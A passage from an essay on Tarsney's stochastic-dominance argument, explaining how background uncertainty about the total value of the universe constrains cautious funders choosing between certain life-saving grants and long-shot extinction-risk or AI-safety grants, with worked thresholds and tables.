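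Widening the background brings the rate closer to 1. If the background is a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range ten times the range of payoffs, the rate is about 1.15, so an expected advantage 15% larger than the disadvantage is enough. For a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the figure is about 22%. With a wide enough background, any difference in expected value is enough.

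An option with lower expected value can never become dominant, so the theorem constrains risk-seeking funders as well as cautious ones. A funder who loves long shots must also give them up when the safe option has clearly higher expected value.

The necessity theorem sets a limit on what background uncertainty can do:

If O stochastically dominates P, then max Δ(x) > max ∫Δ⁻(x − y)b(y)dy, where each maximum is over all values of x.

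The left side is the largest amount by which O raises the chance of reaching any given payoff, ignoring the background. The right side is the largest amount by which O's disadvantages lower the chance of reaching any given level of total value, including the background. If O is better only because of a very improbable prize, the left side can't be larger than the probability of that prize, no matter how big the prize is.

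Tarsney shows the effect by changing the gamble. The chance of causing one death stays at 50%, the chance of success varies, and otherwise nothing happens. He then raises the prize from two lives to 2,000. The table gives the chance of success above which the gamble beats doing nothing, for backgrounds that share a 95% interval of plus or minus 500 lives.

| Prize | Higher expected value | Dominant, Laplace background | Dominant, Cauchy background |
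|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | 0.2523 | 0.2597 |
| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |

If a gamble could save two lives, a funder who respects dominance has almost no more freedom to decline it than one who maximizes expected value. If it could save 2,000, the chance of success must be about 12 times as high before dominance requires taking the gamble as it must be under expected value.

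We can see why by considering a level of total value so low that the Laplace background has only a 1% chance of falling below it. The 50% chance of losing one life raises that chance by a factor of about 1.003, from 1% to about 1.003%. Winning 2,000 lives would prevent nearly all of these shortfalls, but the funder wins only with probability p, so the prize reduces the 1% by at most a fraction p. To offset the increase, p therefore has to be at least about 0.3%, and a prize of 2 million lives would not lower that requirement.

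Although the argument depends on heavy tails, the heavier-tailed Cauchy background makes both requirements slightly stricter in this comparison. This is because the two distributions have the same 95% interval, but the Cauchy is narrower in the middle, where most of the probability is. Half the Cauchy distribution lies within about 39 lives of the center, compared with about 116 for the Laplace.

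The Cauchy distribution also has no expected value, because its tails are too heavy for the sum to converge. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind for the value of humanity's future. A funder who ranked options by the expected total value of the world would then be unable to rank any real options. Stochastic dominance can still rank them, because it compares only probabilities, and Tarsney's theorems use only the expected value of what each option adds. But the theorems assume that this addition has finitely many possible values, so they don't help if the effects of the grant itself have no expected value.

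### How wide is wide enough

Tarsney's sufficiency theorem often requires more background uncertainty than is necessary. In *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion*, Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove a sharper result for a person deciding whether to accept a single gamble. It uses one number for the gamble and one for the background.

The number for the gamble is its riskiness, an index due to the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano. For a gamble X with positive expected value, the riskiness R is the positive number that solves

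E[e^(−X/R)] = 1

where E means expected value. A person with an exponential utility function is indifferent to the gamble if that person's aversion to risk is exactly 1/R, so a riskier gamble has fewer takers. The number for the background is its exponential size:

S = 1 / (the largest value of g′(a)/g(a))

Here g is the density of the background and g′ is its slope. When S is large, the density rises slowly relative to its height, so the tail of bad outcomes is thick. By the theorem, accepting a gamble with positive expected value is dominant whenever R ≤ S.

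For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, R is about $110. If a person's other wealth follows a Laplace distribution, a standard deviation of $156 is enough to make the gamble dominant. For a logistic distribution, which is closer to a bell curve, the required standard deviation is $200. Multiplying the stakes by 50, to $550 and $500, multiplies both standard deviations by 50.

Tarsney's gamble has a riskiness of about 2.1 lives. The exponential size of a Laplace background is the distance over which its density falls by a factor of about 2.7. Tarsney's sufficiency theorem requires this distance to be more than 4.3 lives, while Mu and colleagues' theorem requires only 2.1. The distance is 167 lives in the background with the 500-life interval, so both conditions hold easily.

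These results apply to funders who remain just as cautious when a known background is added. With a known background, the funder who used Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² valued a 50% chance of saving 100 lives at 25 lives. If the background is uncertain, with Tarsney's 500-life interval, the same funder values the gamble at about 46 lives. An interval ten times as wide raises the value to 49.6, close to the 50 lives at which a risk-neutral funder values it. This happens because the formula weights outcomes by their rank, and when the background is uncertain, winning the gamble no longer guarantees that the world ranks among the better outcomes.

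With an exponential utility function, an independent background multiplies both options' expected utilities by the same factor, so it can't change their order as long as the factor is finite. But if the function is steep enough for the funder to refuse a gamble that the theorem makes dominant, the factor is infinite. Both options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the function can't rank them, though the gamble is still dominant.

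### How much the tails matter

The theorem does not apply to a normal distribution, because its tails thin too quickly. If the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, Tarsney's gamble improves the odds of reaching every level of value except those more than about 480 standard deviations below the mean.

A funder could use that gap to justify doing nothing, but only by giving enormous weight to practically impossible outcomes. An exponential utility function steep enough to do this would value a 50% chance of saving 100 lives less than saving one and a half lives for certain. As long as the stakes are small compared with the background, thin tails are therefore much more a technical problem for the argument than a practical one.

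Mu and colleagues also show that thin tails are enough if there is a floor below which losses don't matter, as when bankruptcy law protects a debtor. If wealth is normally distributed around $100,000 and can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of $3,319 makes the $11/$10 gamble dominant. To apply this result, a funder would have to assume that all worlds below some level are equally bad, which few people who care about total value would accept.

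A related theorem in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, applies to any two gambles with finite expected values. If X has a higher expected value than Y, some independent background Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. The paper constructs Z to suit the pair, so the theorem doesn't show that a given person's background would produce dominance. For single gambles, Mu and colleagues show that every large enough background with a thick tail does.

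The constructed background can look ordinary. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, 99% of it is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500, and the remaining 1% supplies the thick tails. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz also point out that adding more independent uncertainty never undoes dominance, so a funder who is sure of one independent source of uncertainty that is wide enough doesn't have to model the others.

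People often don't choose in line with these theorems. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of a US bank, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. By comparison, the value of $100,000 in a stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. The likely explanation is narrow framing, which means judging each gamble as if nothing else were uncertain. A funder who asks only what a grant will achieve is also framing the choice narrowly.

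The survey leaves open whether narrow framing is a mistake. It probably is for money, because the clients will spend their total wealth, whatever its source. It is less obviously a mistake for lives on other planets.

### Methuselah's box

Tarsney admits that his conclusion sounds wrong at first. It implies that whether someone should take a risk in a life-or-death situation can depend on how uncertain they are about creatures in distant galaxies whom they cannot affect. The grant saves the same people however many of these creatures there are, so the creatures seem irrelevant.

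To test this objection, Tarsney imagines that Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah makes only one choice ever, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years. The gamble has an expected value of 150 years. Tarsney thinks Methuselah may reasonably choose either option, since he can't expect his luck to even out over repeated choices.

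Now suppose Methuselah also owns a magic box. After he chooses, the box draws a random number from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with a scale of 10,000 years. A positive number adds that many happy years to his life, and a negative number subtracts them. If the total is below zero, he lives that many unhappy years.

The safe option no longer guarantees him anything. His chance of getting at least 100 happy years is 50% with the safe option and about 50.2% with the gamble. The gamble also gives him a better chance of avoiding 10,000 unhappy years and of enjoying 10,000 happy ones. Because it gives him a better chance of reaching every level, Tarsney concludes that Methuselah should take it. If the scale of the box were less than about 1,600 years, the gamble would not be dominant, and he could again choose either option.

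The contents of the box don't depend on his choice or change how many years each option adds. They matter because his reason for playing safe was to be sure of a decent life, and with the box, he can no longer be sure of one.

Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who cares only about the total amount of happiness. She can do good worth 100 happy years for certain, or take a 10% chance of doing good worth 1,500. Her uncertainty about all the other happiness in the universe has the same distribution as the box. For a utilitarian it doesn't matter whose happiness it is, so Alice's decision has the same structure as Methuselah's. Tarsney extends the point to Bob, who also cares about other kinds of moral reasons, provided he can add them all up on a single scale.

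The comparison is convincing for Alice but weaker for a donor who thinks that separate people's lives don't combine as the years of one life do. Nobody lives through the total value of the universe the way Methuselah will live through all his years. Such a donor can still say that buying bednets ensures particular children will survive, whatever happens in other galaxies. But this donor, like the difference-making donors, rejects the assumption that only total value matters. Someone who accepts that assumption can't treat the children's guaranteed survival as a guarantee about the world's total value.

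### The price of treating distant value as irrelevant

Some people may accept dominance and also hold that independent background value should never affect a choice. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz's theorem implies that they must then always choose the option with the higher expected value, as long as both expected values are finite. For any two such options, the theorem guarantees that some possible background makes the one with the higher expected value dominant, so a person who respects dominance must choose it if that is the background. If the background is irrelevant, the person must also choose it with any other background, or with none.

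Such a person has to maximize expected value in every case, including long shots with tiny probabilities that make the principle look fanatical. A cautious funder who uses the irrelevance objection against Tarsney must therefore either give up dominance or explain why the background is irrelevant in realistic cases but not in the case the theorem constructs.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves a closely related result. If a person gives every gamble a single value, respects dominance, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values, then within a broad class of gambles, that person must value each gamble at its expected value. Foundations that score each grant separately and then add up the scores already work this way, even if they think of themselves as cautious.

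Methuselah's case leaves a puzzle. Suppose he opens the box before choosing. Whatever number he finds, he faces his original choice with a known amount added, and neither option dominates. If he uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², he values the gamble at only 15 years and takes the safe 100 years, no matter what the number is. It is odd that he must take the gamble if the box stays shut, when he knows he would refuse it after seeing any number.

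A person who maximizes expected utility can't end up in this position as long as the utilities involved have finite expected values. If they would prefer the safe option whatever number the box revealed, they would also prefer it before opening the box, and dominance rules that out. The puzzle affects Buchak's theory and any view on which dominance is the only requirement of rationality.

No funder will learn the total value of the universe before making a grant, so the practical advice still holds. But people who find the puzzle disturbing have a reason to prefer expected utility theory to more permissive alternatives.

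### Tarsney's later versions

Tarsney took the more permissive side in the 2020 paper, arguing that avoiding dominated options may be all that rationality requires for choices under uncertainty. He also offered a more modest reading, on which people keep expected utility theory and take into account that they are very uncertain about the background.

Tarsney's later version of the paper, retitled *Expected Value, to a Point* for the journal *Noûs*, gives the modest reading more prominence. The main result is the same, but Tarsney now stresses that it is compatible with expected utility theory. It conflicts only with the view that people must always maximize expected moral value.

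Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position on fanaticism in the short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. On this position, any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, so it must sometimes give great weight to probabilities that seem small. In sufficiently extreme cases, people may still choose either way.

### Theories on which value does not add up

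All these results assume that the value a choice creates adds to the value already there. This assumption doesn't hold in some theories of population ethics. In average utilitarianism, for example, the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so the value of creating a person depends on how well off everyone else is.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that a large background population makes many non-additive theories behave as if value did add up across people. Suppose a funder can create either 10 people with a welfare of 80 or 100 people with a welfare of 60. If nobody else ever exists, average utilitarianism favors the 10 people. Now add a million other people with an average welfare of 50. The 10 people together have 300 points more welfare than 10 people at that average, while the 100 people have 1,000 points more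 than 100 people at that average. Spread over about a million people, the larger surplus raises the average more, so the theory now favors the 100. A background population of just 29 people with the same average welfare would be enough to reverse the ranking.

With a large enough background population, average utilitarianism therefore approaches critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each new life's welfare exceeds a fixed level, in this case the background average. Tarsney and Thomas find that various egalitarian theories similarly approach prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives extra weight to people who are badly off. They argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice, so arguments from the enormous size of the future may succeed even on theories that seem to rule them out.

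A theory can approach an additive theory and still disagree with total utilitarianism. On the average view, a large human future is an improvement only if future people are better off than the background average. That standard is easy to meet if most of the background consists of animals with poor lives, and hard to meet if it consists mainly of flourishing civilizations elsewhere. For the average view to approach an additive theory, the background must also be large compared with the population that the choice affects, and it might not be if preventing extinction could lead to 10^52 lives.

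If an average utilitarian funder doesn't know the average welfare in the rest of the universe, they don't know how much each future life is worth, or even whether it counts as a gain. The value the grant adds then depends on what the background is like, so the funder can't assume the independence that the dominance theorems require.

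## Estimating how uncertain the background is

Background uncertainty constrains a funder only if it is wide compared with what the grant could achieve, so the funder needs at least a rough number for it. The simplest method is to multiply the number of lives outside the funder's control by the spread in the funder's estimates of their average value. If there are 10 billion such lives and the interquartile range for their average value is 0.4 to 0.6 life equivalents, the interquartile range of their total value is 10 billion × 0.2, or 2 billion life equivalents.

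Almost all of this spread comes from not knowing the average. If the average were known and individual lives varied around it independently, with a standard deviation of one life equivalent, the total would have a standard deviation of only 100,000 life equivalents. But any error in a funder's estimate of the average is multiplied by 10 billion in the total. This uncertainty counts as background only if it is about how those lives went. Uncertainty about what makes any life good would also change the value of the grant, so it would not be independent of the choice.

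### Past life on Earth

The most widely repeated figure for the number of humans ever born, about 117 billion, comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* A more recent estimate, from Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), is 66 billion, with a 90% range of 54 to 83 billion. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about life expectancy. According to Random Lives, the higher figure is based on a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years for most of history. Random Lives found no documented population with a life expectancy that low over a long period, and uses 24 years for farming societies.

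This disagreement has little effect on the estimated total number of years lived, because shorter lives would have required more births to keep the population at a given size. A funder who thinks the value of a life depends on its length can therefore use either figure.

Estimating how good those years were is much harder. Perhaps half of all children died before age five. If the middle half of a funder's estimates for the average past life runs from 0.05 to 0.25 life equivalents, the IQR is about 13 billion.

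Animals add far more lives. Tarsney and Thomas start from a low estimate of 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time and assume that 10% die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that makes 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. The same method gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over 500 million years. These counts are probably too low, because many small animals live much less than ten years. *Counting animals* explains that the number of adults alive at one time understates how many animals live over a period, especially in species with many short-lived young.

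Some funders will think a mouse should count for less than a person. If each mammal counts as one-fiftieth of a human, a weight the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests for mice, about 10^16 human-equivalent lives remain. Tarsney and Thomas also try weighting by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex (a human has 2,875 times as many as a mouse), which still leaves about 10^13.

They think average welfare among these animals is probably close to zero, because so many die young, and plausibly negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. The total can be very uncertain even if the average is near zero. With a count of 10^13 animals, a funder whose interquartile range for average welfare runs from −0.08 to 0.02 life equivalents has an interquartile range for the total that is 10^12 life equivalents wide.

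### Life beyond Earth

Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the observable universe contains about 400 billion, and cite evidence that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger, so it would contain at least about 3 trillion. If life arises independently in many places, then at least 99% of it is beyond our reach and belongs to the background of every choice we make.

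Nobody knows how many of those galaxies contain life. Suppose that one galaxy in 3 billion has a civilization with a population of 10 billion that lasts a billion years, and that each person lives for a century. There would then be 1,000 such civilizations with 10^17 lives each, or 10^20 lives in total. Average welfare could be very high or very low. If the middle half of the funder's estimates of average welfare spans one life equivalent per life, for example from −0.25 to 0.75, the IQR of total welfare is 10^20 life equivalents.

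### Other people's choices

Tarsney adds a source of uncertainty that doesn't depend on animals or aliens. Other people will make many choices like the funder's, and nobody knows how those will turn out. If the outcomes are independent, the spread of their total grows with the square root of the number of choices.

Suppose other donors make a million grants, each with a 50% chance of saving 100 lives. The total number of lives saved has a standard deviation of 50,000 and an IQR of about 67,000. That is wide compared with the effect of a single grant, but an IQR of 10^9 would require about 200 trillion such grants. A few decisions with enormous stakes, such as whether governments fight a nuclear war, could contribute much more. But those decisions may also affect whether an extinction-risk grant succeeds, in which case they are not part of the background.

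### Why the tails may be heavy

The main dominance theorems also need tails that fall off no faster than exponentially. Tarsney gives three arguments that they do.

One argument against thin tails appeals to our lack of evidence. If the tails were thinner, the funder would have to think, far enough from the center, that one total is vastly more probable than another that differs by a single life. Tarsney's example involves neighboring totals near minus 19 trillion, and he points out that nothing we know favors one over the other. This is a fair objection to thin tails in principle, but it has little force at realistic totals. Under a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of a billion, the probabilities of those totals differ by only about 0.002%. The probabilities of neighboring totals would not differ by a factor of two until about 700 million standard deviations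 from the center.

Another argument comes from cosmology. In the simplest kind of finite universe, space curves back on itself, much as the surface of a ball does, and a smaller curvature means a larger universe. Tarsney borrows a starting assumption from the cosmologists Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, which they call the astronomer's prior. It treats every value of the curvature parameter Ω between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The tail follows in three steps:

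1. The radius of the universe is proportional to 1/√Ω, so the probability that the radius exceeds a is proportional to 1/a².
2. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the probability that the volume exceeds V is proportional to V^(−2/3).
3. The probability density at volume V is therefore proportional to V^(−5/3).

Under this prior, a universe at least 1,000 times as large is only 100 times less likely. The tail is so heavy that the expected volume is infinite. Measurements rule out strong curvature but can't distinguish between very small values, so they don't eliminate the tail. If they just set a maximum curvature, the middle half of the remaining distribution runs from about 1.5 to 8 times the minimum volume. A distribution can therefore have a moderate IQR despite an extremely heavy tail.

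Total value has this tail only if larger universes don't have correspondingly sparser life and the funder thinks average welfare could be positive or negative. The possibility of negative welfare matters because dominance is hardest to achieve at the bad end of the distribution. A funder certain that life is good on average would get a heavy tail only at the good end.

The remaining argument needs fewer assumptions. A funder who is unsure which distribution is right should average them, and far enough from the center, the average behaves like the distribution with the heaviest tail. Even if the funder gives 99% credence to a normal distribution and only 1% to a Laplace distribution with the same center and standard deviation, the Laplace contributes most of the density beyond about 4.6 standard deviations.

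### Testing the lower bound

Tarsney concludes that the IQR must be at least on the order of 10^9 life equivalents, and may be far larger. The table shows how precisely a funder would have to know the average value of a life to get a smaller IQR.

| What the funder counts | Lives, or human equivalents | Width of the middle estimates that gives an IQR of 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 × 10^9 | 0.12 |
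| All humans ever born | 6.6 × 10^10 | 0.015 |
| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10^13 | 0.0001 |
| Past mammals at one-fiftieth of a human | 10^16 | 10^-7 |
| 1,000 distant civilizations | 10^20 | 10^-11 |

Tarsney's bound is cautious for anyone who counts past humans, let alone animals, because nobody knows the average value of a past human life to within 0.015 life equivalents.

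The bound is less secure for a funder who counts only the present generation. Our World in Data's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) puts the world population at about 8.2 billion in 2025. A funder who is fairly confident about how well those people's lives will go could have an IQR of a few hundred million. The same funder must also leave future people out of the grant's benefits, so preventing extinction would save about 8 billion lives instead of the 10^16 in Bostrom's low estimate.

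Some funders might leave the past out of the background because no choice can change it. Tarsney and Thomas object that a person who wants to make the world better has no reason to care only about its future. They add that the next century will bring at least 10^12 wild mammals whose welfare most choices hardly affect. But weighted by neurons and lifespan, those mammals amount to only about 35 million human lives, so most of the background uncertainty would have to come from human lives.

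Future people are probably a large enough source of background uncertainty. At the current rate of about 132 million births a year, roughly 10 billion more people will be born by 2100, and uncertainty of 0.1 life equivalents about their average welfare gives an IQR of 10^9 life equivalents for their total welfare. Their number is uncertain too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2025) projects that the population will peak at 10.9 billion in 2098, while the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reports a projection of about 10.2 billion in 2100.

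Earth may have the only life in the universe. If so, the 10^20 figure no longer applies, but past mammals still give an IQR of 10^12, which is 1,000 times Tarsney's bound.

Suppose a funder who is unsure whether life is rare gives a 40% chance to an Earth-only universe, with an IQR of 10^12, and a 60% chance to one with an IQR of 10^20. The combined distribution has an enormous IQR, but 40% of the probability is still in a comparatively narrow peak. Dominance has to hold at every level of value, including inside that peak. By Tarsney's necessity theorem, a long shot then needs almost as high a chance of success as it would if the funder were certain of an Earth-only universe. For this purpose, even a 1% chance of an Earth-only universe makes the background equivalent to one with an IQR of about 10^14. Tarsney's rule of thumb for long shots, which relies on the IQR, assumes that the distribution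 has no such peak.

### If the universe is infinite

All these estimates assume a finite universe. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that inflation, an influential theory in cosmology, implies an infinite universe with infinitely many near-copies of everything on Earth. The total value of such a universe is infinite, or undefined if it contains infinite amounts of both good and bad. That total has no meaningful IQR, and saving a life doesn't change it.

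Most proposed solutions compare worlds piece by piece. Suppose two worlds contain the same infinite population, and only three people fare differently. Their lives are worth 0, 1 and 1 in the first world and 1, 0 and 0 in the second. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this principle Sum of Differences. They extend it to uncertain options by multiplying each possible value of a person's life by the difference in its probability between the two options, then adding up the results. Anyone whose prospects are the same under both options doesn't affect the comparison.

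This solves the problem for a risk-neutral funder, whose reasoning never depended on the background. It doesn't restore the case against caution, because distant galaxies cancel out too. To apply dominance, a cautious funder would have to compare, for example, a world where the grant fails and distant beings flourish with one where it succeeds and they suffer. If those worlds differ in infinitely many places, Sum of Differences often can't rank them.

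Tarsney offers a partial solution. If the funder gives some probability to a finite universe, and the choice doesn't change the probability of any infinite outcome, dominance depends only on the finite cases. A funder who is 90% sure that the universe is infinite can then decide as if it were finite. Tarsney admits that this result relies on a simple treatment of infinity that is very unsatisfying, since it counts all infinitely good worlds as equally good.

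An extinction-risk grant may not meet his condition anyway. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that a surviving civilization might one day create new universes or perform infinitely many computations. If so, a grant that makes survival more likely also makes some infinite outcomes more likely.

### Three illustrative backgrounds

The backgrounds below are illustrative. The numbers of lives come from the estimates above, but the uncertainty about average welfare is a judgment that another funder could reasonably change by a factor of ten or more.

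| Background | IQR in life equivalents | What it counts | Width of the middle estimates of average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10^9 | The 8.2 billion people alive today | 0.12 |
| Middle | 10^12 | Past mammals, as 10^13 human-equivalent lives | 0.1 |
| Wide | 10^20 | 1,000 distant civilizations with 10^17 lives each | 1 |

Each assumes a finite universe, independence from the choice, and a Laplace distribution, whose tails are as thin as Tarsney's theorem allows.

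The wide background also assumes the funder is practically certain that life elsewhere is common. A long shot gets the full benefit of an IQR of 10^20 only if the chance that Earth is alone is below about one in 100 million. The middle background has a milder version of the same problem. A funder whose background has an IQR of about 10^10, and who gives a 10% chance to the view that only humans count, should treat the IQR as closer to 10^11.

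## Testing an AI or extinction-risk grant against a certain benefit

Suppose a budget can either save *s* lives for certain or fund an extinction-risk grant that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by *p*. Preventing the catastrophe would save *a* lives, where *a* may be astronomically large. With probability 1 − *p*, the grant makes no difference. If *p* is large enough, background uncertainty makes the grant stochastically dominant over the certain benefit.

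### Deriving the threshold

Pick any level of total value, and suppose the background on its own falls short of it. Saving s lives lifts the world to that level if the shortfall is s or less. The extinction-risk grant does so if it succeeds and the shortfall is a or less. The grant therefore gives the world a better chance of reaching the level whenever

p × (chance of a shortfall of at most a) > chance of a shortfall of at most s

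To dominate, the grant has to pass this test at every level.

A Laplace background makes the calculation easy, because in its lower half the proportion of small shortfalls is the same wherever we set the level. Let λ be the scale of the distribution, which is the distance over which its density falls by a factor of about 2.7. A fraction 1 − e^(−s/λ) of shortfalls are no larger than s, and a fraction 1 − e^(−a/λ) are no larger than a. Dividing the first by the second gives the exact threshold for p:

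(1 − e^(−s/λ)) / (1 − e^(−a/λ))

Above the center of the distribution, small shortfalls make up a lower proportion of the total, so the grant passes more easily there.

In realistic cases s is tiny compared with λ, so the numerator is almost exactly s/λ. If a is also much larger than λ, the denominator is almost exactly 1, and the threshold is about s/λ. The IQR of a Laplace distribution is about 1.39λ, so the threshold is also about 1.39 × s/IQR. For a Cauchy background, the multiplier is about 1.45.

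Tarsney uses a simpler rule of thumb, s/IQR, derived from his necessity theorem. Half of the probability lies within the interquartile range, so the average density there is 0.5/IQR, and some strip of width s must have a probability of at least 0.5 × s/IQR. The long shot can't dominate unless p is at least about as large as the probability of the likeliest such strip. For a Laplace background, this means p must be at least about 0.69 × s/IQR. The exact threshold is twice as high because the background is below its center only half the time, and a successful grant can't help the world reach a level it would have reached anyway. Tarsney's rule lies between these two figures, which is close enough when the other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

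The rule makes his examples easy to check. If the safe option saves 10 lives and the IQR is 10^9 life equivalents, the threshold is about 10^-8. A one-in-a-billion reduction in existential risk beats saving 100 lives if the IQR is well above 10^11. A reduction of 10^-30 would need an IQR of about 10^32 to beat saving 100 lives, a trillion times as wide as the widest of the three backgrounds in the previous section.

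### One million dollars

Suppose a funder has $1 million and can save a life for $5,000, a round figure somewhat above the 2019 estimate of $3,710 for bednets. The safe option saves 200 lives. With an IQR of 10^9, the threshold under Tarsney's rule is 2×10^-7, or one in 5 million. The exact figure for a Laplace background is 2.8×10^-7. At $3,710 per life, the money would save 270 people, and both thresholds would rise by about a third.

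The money won't save exactly 200 people, but the threshold depends almost entirely on the average number saved, because the probability density of the background barely changes over a few hundred lives.

We can also start with how much the grant lowers the risk and calculate the IQR the funder needs. If $1 million lowers the risk by 10^-8, the IQR has to be about 2×10^10. If it lowers the risk by only 2×10^-14, the IQR has to be about 10^16.

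The threshold also depends on what the funder would otherwise do with the money. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares spending $1 million on pandemic-risk research with giving it in cash to people in extreme poverty. He cites a GiveWell estimate that $12,298 in cash transfers does as much good as preventing the death of one child under five. At that rate, the $1 million would be worth about 80 lives, and the threshold with an IQR of 10^9 would fall to about 8×10^-8. But GiveWell rated deworming programs 19.3 times as cost-effective as cash, so with deworming as the alternative, the $1 million would be worth about 1,600 lives and the threshold would be 1.6×10^-6. A funder should compare the grant with the best near-term project it would actually fund, since a weak alternative makes the test too easy to pass.

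### Why a larger future soon stops helping

The table gives the exact thresholds for the $1 million grant when the alternative is saving 200 lives. Each row uses one of the three illustrative backgrounds from the previous section, except the last, which gives the break-even point for a funder who simply maximizes expected value. The columns use different estimates of how many lives the grant would save if it prevented a catastrophe.

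| Background | 8.2 billion lives (people alive today) | 10^16 lives | 10^52 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (IQR 10^9) | 2.8×10^-7 | 2.8×10^-7 | 2.8×10^-7 |
| Middle (IQR 10^12) | 2.5×10^-8 | 2.8×10^-10 | 2.8×10^-10 |
| Wide (IQR 10^20) | 2.4×10^-8 | 2.0×10^-14 | 2.8×10^-18 |
| Expected value alone | 2.4×10^-8 | 2.0×10^-14 | 2.0×10^-50 |

Replacing Bostrom's low estimate of 10^16 lives with his high estimate of 10^52 lowers the expected-value break-even point by 36 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't change the threshold for the narrow and middle backgrounds. Once the future is several times larger than the IQR, a successful grant already makes up almost any plausible shortfall, so a larger future barely raises the chance of reaching a given level.

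This blocks a common reply to doubts about p. Someone who maximizes expected value can say that the future is so large that even a minute chance of saving it is worth a great deal. Under dominance, that reply works only while the future is small compared with the background. Suppose a funder with the narrow background thinks $1 million lowers extinction risk by 10^-8. With 10^16 lives at stake, the grant has 500,000 times the expected value of saving 200 people, but under dominance the funder may still turn it down.

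The threshold in the wide row rises from 2.8×10^-18 to about 2.8×10^-12 if there is a 1% chance that Earth has the only life in the universe.

### When only people now alive count

Preventing near-term human extinction would save about 8.2 billion people. Saving 200 people for certain with bednets has the same expected value as a 2.4×10^-8 chance (about 1 in 41 million) of saving all 8.2 billion. A grant that lowers extinction risk by 10^-7 would save 820 people in expectation, about four times as many as the bednets, without counting future generations.

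This matters for AI because many people who worry about it expect the danger within a few decades. If they are right, a funder can compare AI safety with bednets as two ways of preventing the deaths of existing people. The funder doesn't need a view about space settlement, the value of creating new people or Bostrom's 10^52 lives. But most of today's adults will have died by 2100, so a funder who counts only existing people should leave out most of the risk beyond the next few decades.

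If the background uncertainty is large, the dominance threshold is almost the same as the break-even point for expected value. With the middle background, it is only 0.6% higher. For a funder who also restricts the background to people now alive, an IQR of 10^9 gives a threshold of 2.8×10^-7, about 11 times the break-even point. If that funder is fairly confident about how well today's people will fare and has an IQR of only 3×10^8, the threshold rises to about 9×10^-7. Losing everyone alive would be a very large loss compared with this funder's uncertainty about everything else, which leaves more room for caution.

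### Why the size of the budget cancels out

Doubling the budget doubles the number of lives the safe option saves, which doubles the threshold. If the larger budget also doubles the reduction in risk, the result of the test stays the same.

To see this in general, let c be the cost of saving a life and r the reduction in extinction risk per dollar. A budget of D dollars saves D/c lives or lowers the risk by rD. The condition p > s/λ becomes rD > D/(cλ), and D cancels:

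r > 1/(cλ)

At $5,000 per life saved and an IQR of 10^9, a grant has to lower the risk by at least 2.8×10^-13 per dollar. A billion-dollar grant, which could otherwise save 200,000 people, would have to lower it by at least 2.8×10^-4, or about 0.03 percentage points. Because the required reduction is proportional to the amount spent, a funder can't make a weak program pass by dividing it into small grants, and a large program doesn't fail just because the money could have saved many people with certainty.

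The cancellation holds only if both effects grow in proportion to the money spent. A funder who spends a billion dollars will use up the best opportunities on both sides, perhaps at different rates. Tarsney therefore applies his rule to a marginal unit of resources, meaning the next dollar the funder could spend.

The threshold can be easier to judge as a price. At constant returns, if a $1 million grant lowers the risk by 10^-6, lowering it by a full percentage point costs $10 billion. The table converts the other thresholds the same way.

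| Test | Reduction in risk required from $1 million | Highest acceptable price of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance, narrow background | 2.8×10^-7 | $36 billion |
| Expected value, people alive today | 2.4×10^-8 | $410 billion |
| Dominance, middle background, large future | 2.8×10^-10 | $36 trillion |

For a funder with the middle background who counts future people, caution could justify choosing bednets only if the funder thinks a percentage point costs more than $36 trillion, about a third of the world's annual economic output. With the narrow background, the threshold is $36 billion, and a cost above that is much easier to believe.

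### Estimates of extinction risk from AI

The value of p for an AI grant depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the grant removes. Estimates of the size of the risk vary enormously. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity.

Nobody has measured how much a grant reduces this risk. Total spending on AI safety is also hard to estimate, because AI companies' safety research overlaps with ordinary product development. Even an exact total would show only how much the field spends, and the funder needs to know how much an additional dollar would reduce the risk.

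The table below therefore uses a simple, invented assumption that $100 billion would remove a tenth of the risk at constant returns. A $1 million grant would then remove one millionth of the risk. The IQR column shows how much background uncertainty a funder needs for the grant to dominate saving 200 lives, if the future is large.

| Who made the estimate | Risk from AI | Effect of $1 million | IQR needed | Why the estimate is soft |
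|---|---|---|---|---|
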